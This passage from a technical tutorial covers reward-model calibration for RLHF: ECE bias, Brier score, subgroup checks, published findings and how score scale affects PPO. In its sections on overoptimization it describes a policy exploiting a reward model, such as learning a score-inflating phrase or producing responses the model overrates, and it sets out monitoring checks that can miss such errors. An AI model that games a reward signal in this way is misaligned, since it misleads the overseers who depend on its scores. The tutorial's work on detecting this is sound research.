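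Unlike the ECE, the slope needs no bins and shows whether the score gaps are too large or too small. It also gives the factor by which they are off, which is directly relevant to PPO.

### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

The ECE averages absolute deviations, so random errors in different bins can't cancel. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated and each bin has 20 pairs with predictions near 75%. The standard error of the observed agreement is √(0.75 · 0.25/20), or 0.097. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is about 0.8 standard errors, so the ECE will average about 0.08 even though the true calibration error is zero. Adding more bins of the same size doesn't help, because the expected absolute deviation in each bin is still about 0.08.

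The same model and labels can therefore have very different ECEs depending on the binning. A perfectly calibrated model with the predictions of the worked example has an expected ECE of about 0.016 in the five bins above. With the 2,000 pairs split into 100 bins of 20, its expected ECE would be about 0.07, almost as high as the overconfident model's 0.075 in five bins. A published ECE is hard to interpret without the number of pairs and the binning.

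Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model by drawing 200 predictions from a distribution fitted to an image classifier and generating labels with exactly the predicted probabilities. Over a million repetitions, the ECE computed in 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true calibration error was zero. They found that this bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. It can also lead to the wrong choice of correction method. They compared three methods on each of ten image classifiers, and the usual ECE picked the same method as a more careful estimate of the true error in only three cases.

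### Allowing for chance

A simple remedy is to simulate a calibrated model using the reward model's own predictions. The simulation replaces each pair's human label with a random draw that agrees with the reward model with exactly the predicted probability, then recomputes the ECE in the same bins. Repeating this a thousand times shows which ECEs a calibrated model would produce, and requires no new labels. In the worked example, the simulated ECEs would average 0.016 and seldom exceed 0.03, so the observed 0.075 is too large to attribute to chance. With 100 bins of 20 pairs each, an ECE of 0.075 would be normal for a calibrated model.

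The simulation treats all pairs as independent, which is wrong if several come from the same prompt. Suppose the 450 pairs in the second bin came from 90 prompts, five pairs each, and outcomes for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 · 0.2 = 1.8, and the standard error would rise from 2.3 to 3.1 points. The five-point deviation would then be 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.2.

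Resampling by prompt accounts for the correlation between pairs that share a prompt, without requiring us to estimate it. We draw prompts at random with replacement until we have as many as in the test set, include all the pairs from each prompt drawn, and recompute the bin averages and the slope. We repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When a test set consists of conversations with several comparisons each, we resample conversations instead of prompts.

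This method works well for bin averages and the slope, but less well for the ECE. Resampling adds random variation to that already in the labels, so resampled ECEs tend to be even higher than the original. The interval will almost never include zero, even for a calibrated model. The simulation is a better way to decide whether an ECE is compatible with calibration.

Another approach is to subtract the expected contribution of chance. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from weather forecasting that does this for the squared error. For a bin with n pairs, mean prediction c and observed agreement a, it uses

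(a − c)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1)

and averages the result over the bins, weighted by the number of pairs. The subtracted term is the same correction that applies to vote shares from a few raters. For the calibrated model with 20 pairs per bin, the two terms cancel on average. In the worked example, the squared calibration error falls from 0.0073 to 0.0068, so chance had contributed little. In the bottom bin the result is slightly negative, which is another way of finding no evidence of an error there.

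Kumar and colleagues prove that the ordinary estimate of the squared calibration error needs a number of labels proportional to the number of bins B, while the corrected estimate needs a number proportional only to √B. They also offer a correction for the ECE itself, which worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as observed agreement rises from each bin to the next. They treat a fall in agreement as confidence increases as a sign that the bins have become too small. This assumption may not hold for reward models, since agreement could really fall at extreme scores if the reward model badly misjudges a certain kind of response. In their simulations, their method was more accurate than the subtraction method for miscalibrated models but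 less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones.

Smoothing avoids hard bin edges. At each predicted probability, we average the human choices on all pairs, giving more weight to pairs with nearby predictions. The bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, replaces the number of bins. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used SmoothECE, a smoothed measure, with a bandwidth of 0.05 to make the results comparable with those from bins of that width. SmoothECE bounds the distance between the predictions and the nearest perfectly calibrated predictions, but the bounds are loose at this bandwidth, so a SmoothECE of 0.075 implies only that the distance is between about 0.004 and 0.125.

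In practice, smoothed and binned curves often look alike. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a statistics paper, plots its results both ways, and the curves mostly agree. When the two disagree for a reward model, the binned curve probably depends on where the bin edges fall.

### Brier score and log loss

A low ECE doesn't mean that a reward model is useful. On folded pairs, a model that gives every response the same score has an ECE of exactly zero, because each tie counts as half an agreement.

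The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, (conf − agree)², with ties scored as if one response had won. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. For pairs in bins, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = 0.25 − resolution + calibration error.

The calibration error is the average of (a − c)² over the pairs, where a and c are the observed agreement and mean prediction in a pair's bin. Resolution is the average of (a − 0.5)², which is high if the model can identify pairs where people mostly agree with its choice. The split is exact if all predictions within a bin are equal. Kumar and colleagues use an equivalent split into squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which corresponds to 0.25 minus resolution.

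In the worked example, the resolution is 0.032 and the calibration error is 0.007, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.032 + 0.007 = 0.225. The reward model's ability to separate the pairs could improve the score by 0.032 over always predicting 50%, but overconfidence cancels a little under a quarter of that improvement.

Log loss, the loss used in training, also combines calibration and resolution but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. We can compare both measures for four sets of predictions on the same 2,000 pairs, again replacing each prediction with its bin average.

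| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 65% for the favoured response in every pair | 65% | 0 | 0.227 | 0.647 |
| The original model | 65% | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.656 |
| The original model with gaps multiplied by 0.55 | 65% | 0.010 | 0.218 | 0.626 |

The second row keeps the original model's ranking but gives every pair the same confidence. Its ECE is zero, yet its Brier score is slightly worse than the original model's because it no longer separates clear pairs from close ones. Its log loss is better, though, because people disagree with 18% of the predictions in the original model's top bin, and each disagreement has a log loss of 3.0. Squared error can't exceed 1 on any pair, so it penalizes these mistakes less.

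Neither measure is right in general, and when they disagree, the largest gaps usually deserve a closer look. The last row does best on both measures and shows how much of the original model's loss comes from the size of its scores. Its slope was fitted to these same pairs, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a fresh test set.

Both measures can be computed from the individual pairs without bins, but they depend on how much raters disagree. A reward model tested on close comparisons will score worse than an equally good one tested on easy comparisons, so these measures are suited to comparing models on the same pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which is about learning rewards for control tasks rather than language models, reports the Brier score and an ECE from ten bins. Reporting both, along with the slope, seems a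 good minimum for language models too.

A plot can also show both parts. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots sharpness together with the calibration curve. With a smoothed calibration curve alone, two correction methods were much harder to tell apart, although they differed in how much useful variation they left in the predictions.

### Separate curves by task, length and source model

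A pooled curve can look perfect when the reward model is miscalibrated on every kind of pair. Suppose the 80% bin contains 500 pairs about programming, where people agree with the model 90% of the time, and 500 pairs of stories, where they agree 70% of the time. The pooled agreement is 80%, as predicted, but the score gaps are too small for programming and too large for stories. PPO trains on both kinds of prompt, and the errors don't cancel in training as they do in the pooled average.

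It is natural to split the data by task first. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) ranked reward models by ECE and by accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model picks the best of four responses. The two rankings matched most closely for safety and staying on topic, and least for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small error can make an answer entirely wrong. They also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't imply calibration on choosing the best response from a larger set, or the reverse, so their ECEs, measured on sets of four, can't be compared with ECEs measured on pairs.

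Splitting the pairs by language is also useful. LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on summaries of English texts and found an ECE of 14.5%. When they translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, the ECE averaged 20.0%.

Length needs a different treatment, because folding can hide a preference for longer answers. Suppose a reward model is calibrated except that it adds half a point to the longer response. Among pairs with a prediction of 80%, people agree with the model 71% of the time when it favours the longer response and 87% of the time when it favours the shorter one. With equal numbers of each, the folded curve shows 79% agreement, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Splitting the pairs by average length wouldn't reveal the bias, since both cases can occur at any length.

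To fix this, we order each pair by length instead of folding it. We compute the gap as the longer response's score minus the shorter one's, and record whether the person chose the longer response. The deviations then all have the same sign. A constant term also becomes meaningful. Fitting σ(a · gap + b) to these pairs would give a slope a of 1 and a constant b of −0.5, which exactly cancels the bonus that the reward model should not have added.

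The same approach works for the language model that wrote each response. *CHARM* (2025) took responses from 24 language models and counted how often a reward model scored one language model's answers above another's. It compared these win rates with those implied by Elo ratings, which summarise human votes in head-to-head contests. Some language models won more often under the reward model than their ratings implied. If such a language model appears in half of the test pairs, the pooled curve can hide the error, as it can with length. To check calibration, we can put one language model's response first in every pair and compare the average predicted probability that it is preferred with the share of people who chose it.

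The level of the scores also matters, because PPO pushes the policy towards high scores. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. This drop alone doesn't show miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be less accurate on pairs with small gaps. A separate calibration curve for high-scoring pairs would show whether accuracy fell further than the gaps predict.

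Splitting the data into subgroups requires many more labels, since five bins of 180 labels come to 900 for each subgroup. Three tasks, two length categories and four source models form 24 combinations, which would need 21,600 labels. Splitting by one variable at a time requires far fewer because each split reuses the same labels. Fitting only a slope in each subgroup also reduces the number needed. With 200 pairs distributed as in the worked example, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.12, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.55 from 1 but not 0.9 from 1.

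With many subgroups, some will look miscalibrated by chance. Twenty-four subgroups with five bins each give 120 points, and five or six of them should deviate by more than two standard errors even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated. It is safer to choose the subgroups before looking at the results, and to check any surprising deviation with new labels before acting on it.

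## What checks have found, on held-out data and on the trained policy's responses

Reward models have ranged from almost perfectly calibrated to badly overconfident, even on pairs much like their training data. The errors tend to grow on responses less like that data, and PPO moves the policy towards responses that the data doesn't include. Most of the measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and concern models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what causes miscalibration than of how large it is today.

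### Results on held-out comparisons

The oldest and most encouraging result comes from Bai and colleagues, who found in 2022 that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them a little more often than the score gaps implied. Bai and colleagues added that reward gains during PPO would predict people's preferences only if the policy's users resembled the crowdworkers and its scores stayed within the range the check covered.

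Their filtering of weak preferences adds a third condition, because on all pairs the same models would probably be somewhat overconfident.

A reward model that is well calibrated on one kind of comparison may be badly calibrated on another. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness alone, the models scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A folded prediction is never below 50%, so a model that is right on fewer than half the pairs must be overconfident. Its calibration slope would probably be negative, and shrinking its scores could not fix the miscalibration.

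In 2023, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on five preference datasets at once and compared them with models trained on each dataset separately. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about the same, but calibration was generally worse after mixed training. The mixed models had ECEs between 0.015 and 0.028. Reweighting the datasets in every batch lowered these to between 0.008 and 0.014 and changed accuracy by less than a point.

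These low ECEs mean that the paper's code almost certainly folded the pairs, despite the doubt about its definition of confidence. If the code had followed the formula literally, the ordering trap would have made an ECE below 0.02 very unlikely for a model with 65% accuracy. But chance also matters at values this small. In the earlier example with 2,000 pairs, a perfectly calibrated model had an average ECE of 0.016, so a drop from 0.015 to 0.008 is convincing only if the test set was several times larger than that.

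Zeng and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses per prompt, and fine-tuned a language model on those picks. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the language model trained with the better-calibrated reward model in 44 or 45% of comparisons and the other in 32 to 34%. They take this as evidence that calibration improves alignment. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which of four responses scores highest, however, so smaller score gaps alone can't explain the improvement. The new training method must also have changed some rankings in ways that didn't show up in pairwise accuracy.

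LeVine and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.145 on English summaries, and Shen and colleagues measured 0.183 before swapping any labels. Both are about ten times as large. The spread shows that log loss alone doesn't reliably produce a calibrated model. It can't establish which training method is best, because the models, labels and test pairs all differed.

More recently, Thies and colleagues checked the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They excluded two models trained by another method, whose scores have no Bradley–Terry interpretation. For each prompt with four responses, the natural probability that response i is best is

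e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

The paper's appendix gives this formula without the exponentials. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and adding a constant to all four would change the ratio as written. The reported ECEs therefore make sense only if the symbol in the appendix stands for the exponentiated score.

The study also pools the predictions for all four responses, which makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model assigns 85% to its top response and 5% to each of the others, but the top response is correct 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The error on the top response is 0.15, but pooling all four predictions gives an ECE of (0.15 + 3 · 0.05)/4 = 0.075.

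The best-calibrated models also tended to rank high on the leaderboard, partly because if several overconfident models are equally confident, the most accurate one is automatically the best calibrated. The test also measured calibration against the benchmark's correct answers rather than people's choices, so a model calibrated to individual raters could look underconfident, just as it does against majority votes.

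*CHARM* tested five reward models on responses to 805 prompts, looking for errors tied to the source of a response. The largest mismatch was for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's open model fine-tuned on preferences, compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The mismatch is the difference between the reward model's average preference probability and the win rate implied by Elo ratings, divided by the larger of that win rate and its complement. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. If the Elo ratings implied a 40% win rate for Gemma, for example, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean that the reward model's average preference probability for Gemma was 78%.

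The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write their own prompts and vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between those prompts and the 805 in the test. Labels on the same responses would settle whether it does.

### Causes, and the direction in which each one pushes

Overfitting makes a reward model overconfident on new pairs, and Bai and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data to limit it. We can detect overfitting by fitting the calibration slope separately on the training pairs and the held-out pairs. A slope near 1 on the training pairs and well below 1 on the held-out pairs points to overfitting. If the slope is low on both, the loss is a more likely cause.

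Some developers change the loss by subtracting a margin m from the gap, so that the model keeps widening a gap until the chosen response is ahead by a comfortable distance. The loss on one comparison is then −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). Suppose a share q of people prefer A to B. The best gap d no longer equals the log odds of q, but solves

q · σ(m − d) = (1 − q) · σ(m + d).

With m = 0, this gives the usual log odds. With m = 1 and q = 0.73, the best gap is 1.64 instead of 1, which implies a preference probability of 84%. The margin has no effect when people are evenly split, and adds almost the full m to the gap when they nearly all agree. No single multiplier can undo this effect, so the calibration slope corrects it only approximately.

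Training on majority votes or only on strong preferences has a similar effect when the test uses individual labels on all pairs. Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect. The table gives the probability a reward model would predict if it perfectly fitted each kind of training data.

| Share of people who prefer A | Loss with a margin of 1 | Majority of five raters | 30% of labels swapped |
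|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| 73% | 84% | 87% | 59% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.9% | 68% |

Two causes of miscalibration can partly cancel each other, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where swapping labels offset some of the original overconfidence. Before they swapped any labels, models trained on the four datasets differed in confidence, even with equal numbers of training examples. As they added noise, predictions from models trained on Anthropic's data and on a set of chatbot votes moved towards one half sooner than the others. They suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

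A calibration check can't detect label noise if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. If a model predicts 59% for the middle row of the table, 59% of the noisy test labels will agree with it.

Pooling raters who disagree can make a reward model underconfident about close pairs and overconfident about distant ones. Suppose half of all raters care about a difference in style and consider A 2 points better than B, and B 2 points better than C. The other raters are indifferent and choose at random. Overall, 69% of choices favour A over B, 69% favour B over C, and 74% favour A over C. In a reward model, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Trained on equal numbers of each pair, the model learns gaps of 0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, which predict 65%, 65% and 78%.

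Bai and colleagues suspected an error of this kind. They noted that even if two score gaps of 2 are each well calibrated, their combined gap of 4 may be too large. PPO improves a policy in many small steps, which add up to its total distance from the reference policy. A reward model could therefore pass a check on close pairs and still overestimate the total improvement.

Pooling also affects what the scores mean. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, describe a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that applies when raters' preferences depend on something the model can't observe. If the training pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of winning a comparison, not by their average benefit to people. If 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly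 prefer B, A gets the higher score. This is correct for calibration, since 60% of raters do choose A, but the score may not be what the developer wanted to maximise.

Mixing preferences therefore doesn't always shift calibration in the same direction. Bai and colleagues saw slight underconfidence after combining helpfulness and harmlessness, while Zeng and colleagues attributed the poor calibration of ordinary training to score gaps that were too large. A possible reason is that a large reward model can usually identify a harmful request from the prompt and apply a different standard to it, but can't identify which rater will read the response.

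### Why the trained policy's responses need their own check

In theory, training need not make calibration worse. As Rafailov and colleagues note, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Responses to the same prompt with the same score get the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. If the preference probabilities were right for every prompt and every pair of scores before training, they would therefore still be right afterwards.

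A calibration check can't establish anything so detailed, because it averages over prompts and over high and low scores, and it contains few of the very high scores that a trained policy obtains. We can estimate how few by comparing PPO with picking the best of N responses from the reference policy. Bai and colleagues use log N as the KL divergence for this selection, and suggest that much of RLHF training may behave similarly. A KL divergence of 10 then corresponds to the best of about 22,000 responses. A test set of a few thousand ordinary pairs is unlikely to contain even one response with such a high score.

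In the paper's runs, the penalty did little to keep the policy near familiar text. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. PPO also only approximates the ideal policy, so it may favour one kind of response among those with equal scores. If the reward model overrates that kind, checking pairs from the reference policy won't reveal the error.

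The overrated language models in *CHARM* had all gone through preference optimization. We would expect this if training on preferences leads models to produce responses that reward models overrate, although *CHARM* doesn't test that explanation. A PPO policy is at even greater risk of being overrated, because it trains on scores from the same reward model that is later used to measure its progress.

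LeVine and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar text directly by translating the prompts, which were the texts to summarise, as well as the summaries. The last column assumes that the model was overconfident in every bin, in which case average confidence is accuracy plus ECE.

| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
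| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

When only the responses changed, accuracy fell by almost seven points while confidence hardly moved. Unfamiliar prompts did much less harm. PPO usually keeps the prompts fixed and changes the responses, so testing the reward model on new prompts with old responses would miss the more damaging shift.

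LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Overconfidence was worst when they altered a modest share of the words, and altering about 15% gave results similar to those for the translated responses. When they garbled responses heavily, the reward model's confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original text. They doubt that the human labels still apply to such responses, so this improvement may mean little.

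The study covers one reward model on one task, and its random edits differ from the changes PPO produces. The results still suggest that a reward model is most likely to mislead when a response looks almost normal. The problem could be worse under PPO than with random edits, because PPO favours changes that raise the score.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar responses without human labels by using the energy score, −log(e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)), which treats a pair of responses as unfamiliar when the reward model scores both low. Given one pair with translated responses and one in English, it identified the translated pair 73% of the time. It is poorly suited to PPO, though, because a policy that learns to exploit the reward model gets high rewards, so its responses would look especially familiar.

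### Signs of overoptimization in Anthropic's training runs

Overoptimization means continuing to raise the reward model's scores after the responses have stopped improving. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model, then scored the policies' responses with both. Because the two models' scores are offset by different constants, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses before comparing the scores.

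The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave it higher average scores than the second did. The second model had learned from comparisons that neither the policy nor the first model had seen, so the difference shows how much of the apparent progress depended on quirks of one dataset. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

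This test needs no new human labels, but it can miss serious errors. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so both reward models could learn the workers' preference for responses with broken web links. Their scores would then still agree while PPO filled the responses with such links.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare policies from different stages of training. They converted reward scores into Elo ratings, with a score gap of 1 equal to about 174 points, and compared these with ratings based on the workers' choices. The reward model predicted considerably more improvement than the workers' choices showed.

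Much of the discrepancy came from differences between the conversations. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the comparison with people, the policies being tested had also written the earlier turns. Scoring the conversations from the human test brought the prediction closer to the workers' choices. So even with good labels, a monitoring check can be wrong about deployment if its prompts don't resemble real use.

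Replacing the scores with the reward model's choice of winner made little further difference. This doesn't rule out errors in the size of the score gaps, because choosing a winner also exaggerates the difference between policies. If a calibrated model gives one policy a 73% chance of winning each pair, choosing the likelier winner gives that policy a 100% win rate.

Their final reward model was also less accurate on responses from better policies. It was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from early models, 70% when a reward model had selected the responses, and 67% when the responses came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Besides the closeness of high scores, Bai and colleagues give two possible reasons why accuracy might drop among high-scoring pairs: good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contain few of them. If the reward model's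 average confidence had also fallen to 67% on the last set, it would still have been calibrated there.

They also say that calibration worsens at higher scores, citing their calibration plot. But that plot groups pairs of responses by the difference between their scores, and two excellent responses can have the same difference as two poor ones. The plot therefore can't show whether calibration depends on how high the scores are.

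At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a failure that was obvious without a plot. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's scores were still in the normal range, so a check that pooled the two kinds of prompt could have missed the problem.

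### Repeating the check during training

The following procedure adapts the held-out check to the policy's own responses.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the reward model's training nor PPO will use, and choose the checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, sample two responses to every prompt from the policy and one from the reference policy, with the same sampling settings as in training.
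3. Form pairs of two policy responses, and separate pairs of one policy response and one reference response.
4. Ask people to choose between them under the same instructions that produced the reward model's training labels. Hide the scores and sources, and randomise the order.
5. Fit the calibration slope to the policy-against-policy pairs.
6. On the policy-against-reference pairs, compare the average predicted win rate with the observed one.

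Checkpoints should be chosen by the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy rather than by training time. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence, so checkpoints at divergences of 1, 4, 9 and 16 are about equally far apart in reward.

Pairs of two policy responses detect different errors from pairs that match a policy response with a reference policy response. Suppose the policy learns a phrase that adds 2 points to every response without making any of them better. The gap between two of its responses to the same prompt doesn't change, so the slope looks normal. The bonus doesn't cancel when we compare the policy with the reference policy. If the policy's responses are better by 1 point, the reward model gives a gap of 3 and predicts a win rate of 95%, while people prefer the policy 73% of the time.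 For this comparison we should always put the policy's response first and not fold the pairs, as with length.

Conversely, the reward model may correctly predict that the policy is clearly better than the reference policy, but no longer be able to tell the policy's better responses from its worse ones. PPO compares each response with what the policy could be expected to write, so this error affects the next update even though the average win rate looks good.

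Pairs in which both responses come from the trained policy need more labels, because the gaps between their scores are usually small. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, and similar responses get similar scores. With typical gaps of 0.5, it takes about 1,000 pairs to measure the slope with a standard error of 0.13. We can save labels by sampling eight responses to each prompt and choosing pairs with larger gaps. We can select pairs by score because calibration concerns how people choose given the scores, but we can't drop pairs that raters find too close. For the win rate against the reference policy, 400 pairs give a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

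Raters may become stricter or more tired over a long run. Adding some pairs from the original test set to each batch helps detect this. The reward model's predictions for those pairs never change, so if the raters' agreement with them drops, the raters have changed.

An invented example shows how to read the results.

| KL divergence | Predicted win rate against reference | Observed win rate | Slope on policy pairs |
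|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 61% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 73% | 70% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 82% | 74% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 88% | 72% | 0.20 |

At a divergence of 9, the reward model is overconfident, but people still seem to prefer the newer policy. This calls for more labels or a correction to the scores, but not necessarily for stopping training. At 16, the predicted win rate has risen by another six points, while the observed rate has not risen. The slope is also less than two standard errors above zero, so the reward model may no longer be able to rank the policy's responses.

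Either result at 16 is a reason to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. The choice between the checkpoints at 4 and 9 is less clear than it looks in the table. The rise from 70 to 74% has a standard error of about three points, so the policy may not have improved after 4.

It is best to write down the halting rule before training begins, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away disappointing labels. A reasonable rule is to halt if the observed win rate fails to rise between two checkpoints while the predicted rate clearly rises, or if the slope's 95% interval includes zero. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a team with a larger labelling budget could use stricter ones. Measuring each major kind of prompt separately is worth the extra labels, since harmlessness can get worse while helpfulness is still improving.

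The labels remain useful after a halt because they cover the responses on which the reward model has the least data. Bai and colleagues tested such data by training two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of early models' responses, and the second used an even mixture of early responses, selected responses and responses from trained policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second.

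## What PPO does with scores that are too large or too small

The simplest calibration error occurs when a reward model makes every score gap too large, or too small, by the same factor. In the penalized objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Whether the error changes the trained policy depends on the implementation, because some normalization steps remove the factor and others come too late to undo its effect.

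### From a score to a gradient

Reward models score complete responses, while PPO changes the probabilities of single tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarization with open models and documents how the code uses a response's score to update its tokens' probabilities. For a response of T tokens, the update goes as follows.

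1. The reward model gives the response a score r.
2. The trainer computes a penalty term for each token, k_t = −β · log(π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)). Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens.
3. The reward for a token is R_t = k_t, except that the last token gets R_T = k_T + r.
4. The return from token t onwards is G_t = R_t + … + R_T.
5. The value network predicts this return as V_t, and the advantage is A_t = G_t − V_t.
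6. Many implementations normalize the advantages by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.
7. The probability ratio is ρ_t = π(y_t)/π_old(y_t), where π_old is the policy that wrote the response.
8. PPO maximises the average of min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t), usually with ε = 0.2.
9. The gradient for a token is ρ_t · A_t · ∇log π(y_t), or zero once the clipping applies.

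For step 5, Huang and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which replaces G_t − V_t with a weighted sum of the value network's later errors. The weights don't depend on the scores, so the advantages keep the scores' scale. Huang and colleagues also start the value network from a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are on the same inflated or shrunken scale.

To see what the factor does, suppose β is 0.05 and the policy gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.30 where the reference policy gives 0.20. The penalty is 0.05 · log 1.5 ≈ 0.02 per token, or about 1.0 for the whole response. With a score of 4.5, the return from the first token is 3.5. If the value network predicted a return of 3.0, corresponding to a score of 3.5 minus a penalty of 0.5, the first token's advantage is 0.5, because the score was 1.0 higher than predicted and the penalty was 0.5 larger.

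Now suppose the calibration slope is 0.55. The score should have been only 0.55 higher than expected, which leaves an advantage of 0.05, a tenth of the one PPO used. A second response with a score of 4.3 and the same penalty has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with the inflated scores, but 0.44 − 0.5 = −0.06 with calibrated ones. PPO makes this response more likely, but would have made it less likely with calibrated scores.

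### The policy that maximises the objective

The best policy under the penalised objective reweights the reference policy by e^(r/β), as Rafailov and colleagues noted, and a short derivation shows why. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible responses. Define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and

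J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof and notes that the result is well known.

The formula contains the score only as r/β. If the calibration slope is a, the calibrated score is a · r, and exp(r/β) = exp(a·r/(aβ)). Training on the raw scores with coefficient β therefore has the same optimum as training on calibrated scores with coefficient aβ. With a slope of 0.55, a nominal β of 0.05 is equivalent to a β of 0.0275 on calibrated scores.

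*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a reward model with a slope of 0.55 makes the policy count the same human preferences about 1.8 times. The paper also notes that β "can be absorbed into r", which is the effective-β argument in reverse.

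Calibration fixes the units of the reward, but β, the weight on the KL penalty, still determines how strongly the reward changes the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) says that a calibrated reward makes training with a KL penalty a principled Bayesian update, which is too strong a claim for its own setup. In the derivation by Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of a probability and β is 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor use the probability itself as the reward and set β to 0.001. For two responses with 80% and 40% chances of being correct, Bayes' rule would double the odds of the first over the second, while their objective multiplies them by e^400.

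### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy writes only two responses to a prompt, each half the time. The reward model gives them a gap of 2.0, its slope is 0.55, and β is 1 in score units. The optimum has odds of e² = 7.4 to 1 and puts 88% on the favoured response. With the calibrated gap of 1.1, the odds would be 3.0 to 1 and the share 75%, which is also the share of people who prefer that response. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 nats instead of 0.13. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

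An underconfident reward model has the opposite effect. If it gave the same pair a gap of only 0.6, its slope would be 1.83, so a nominal β of 1 would act like 1.83 and the policy would stop at 65%.

| Reward model | Gap | Share on the favoured response | KL divergence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1.1 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.144 |
| Overconfident, slope 0.55 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.091 |
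| Underconfident, slope 1.83 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.04 | 0.117 |

The last column is the average calibrated score, measured from the midpoint between the two responses, minus the KL divergence. It would be zero without training. Although the two miscalibrated models are off by nearly the same factor, the overconfident one lowers this value about twice as much. An underconfident reward model is also easier to recover from, because we can lower β and continue training. A policy that has moved too far may already be writing responses on which nobody has checked the reward model.

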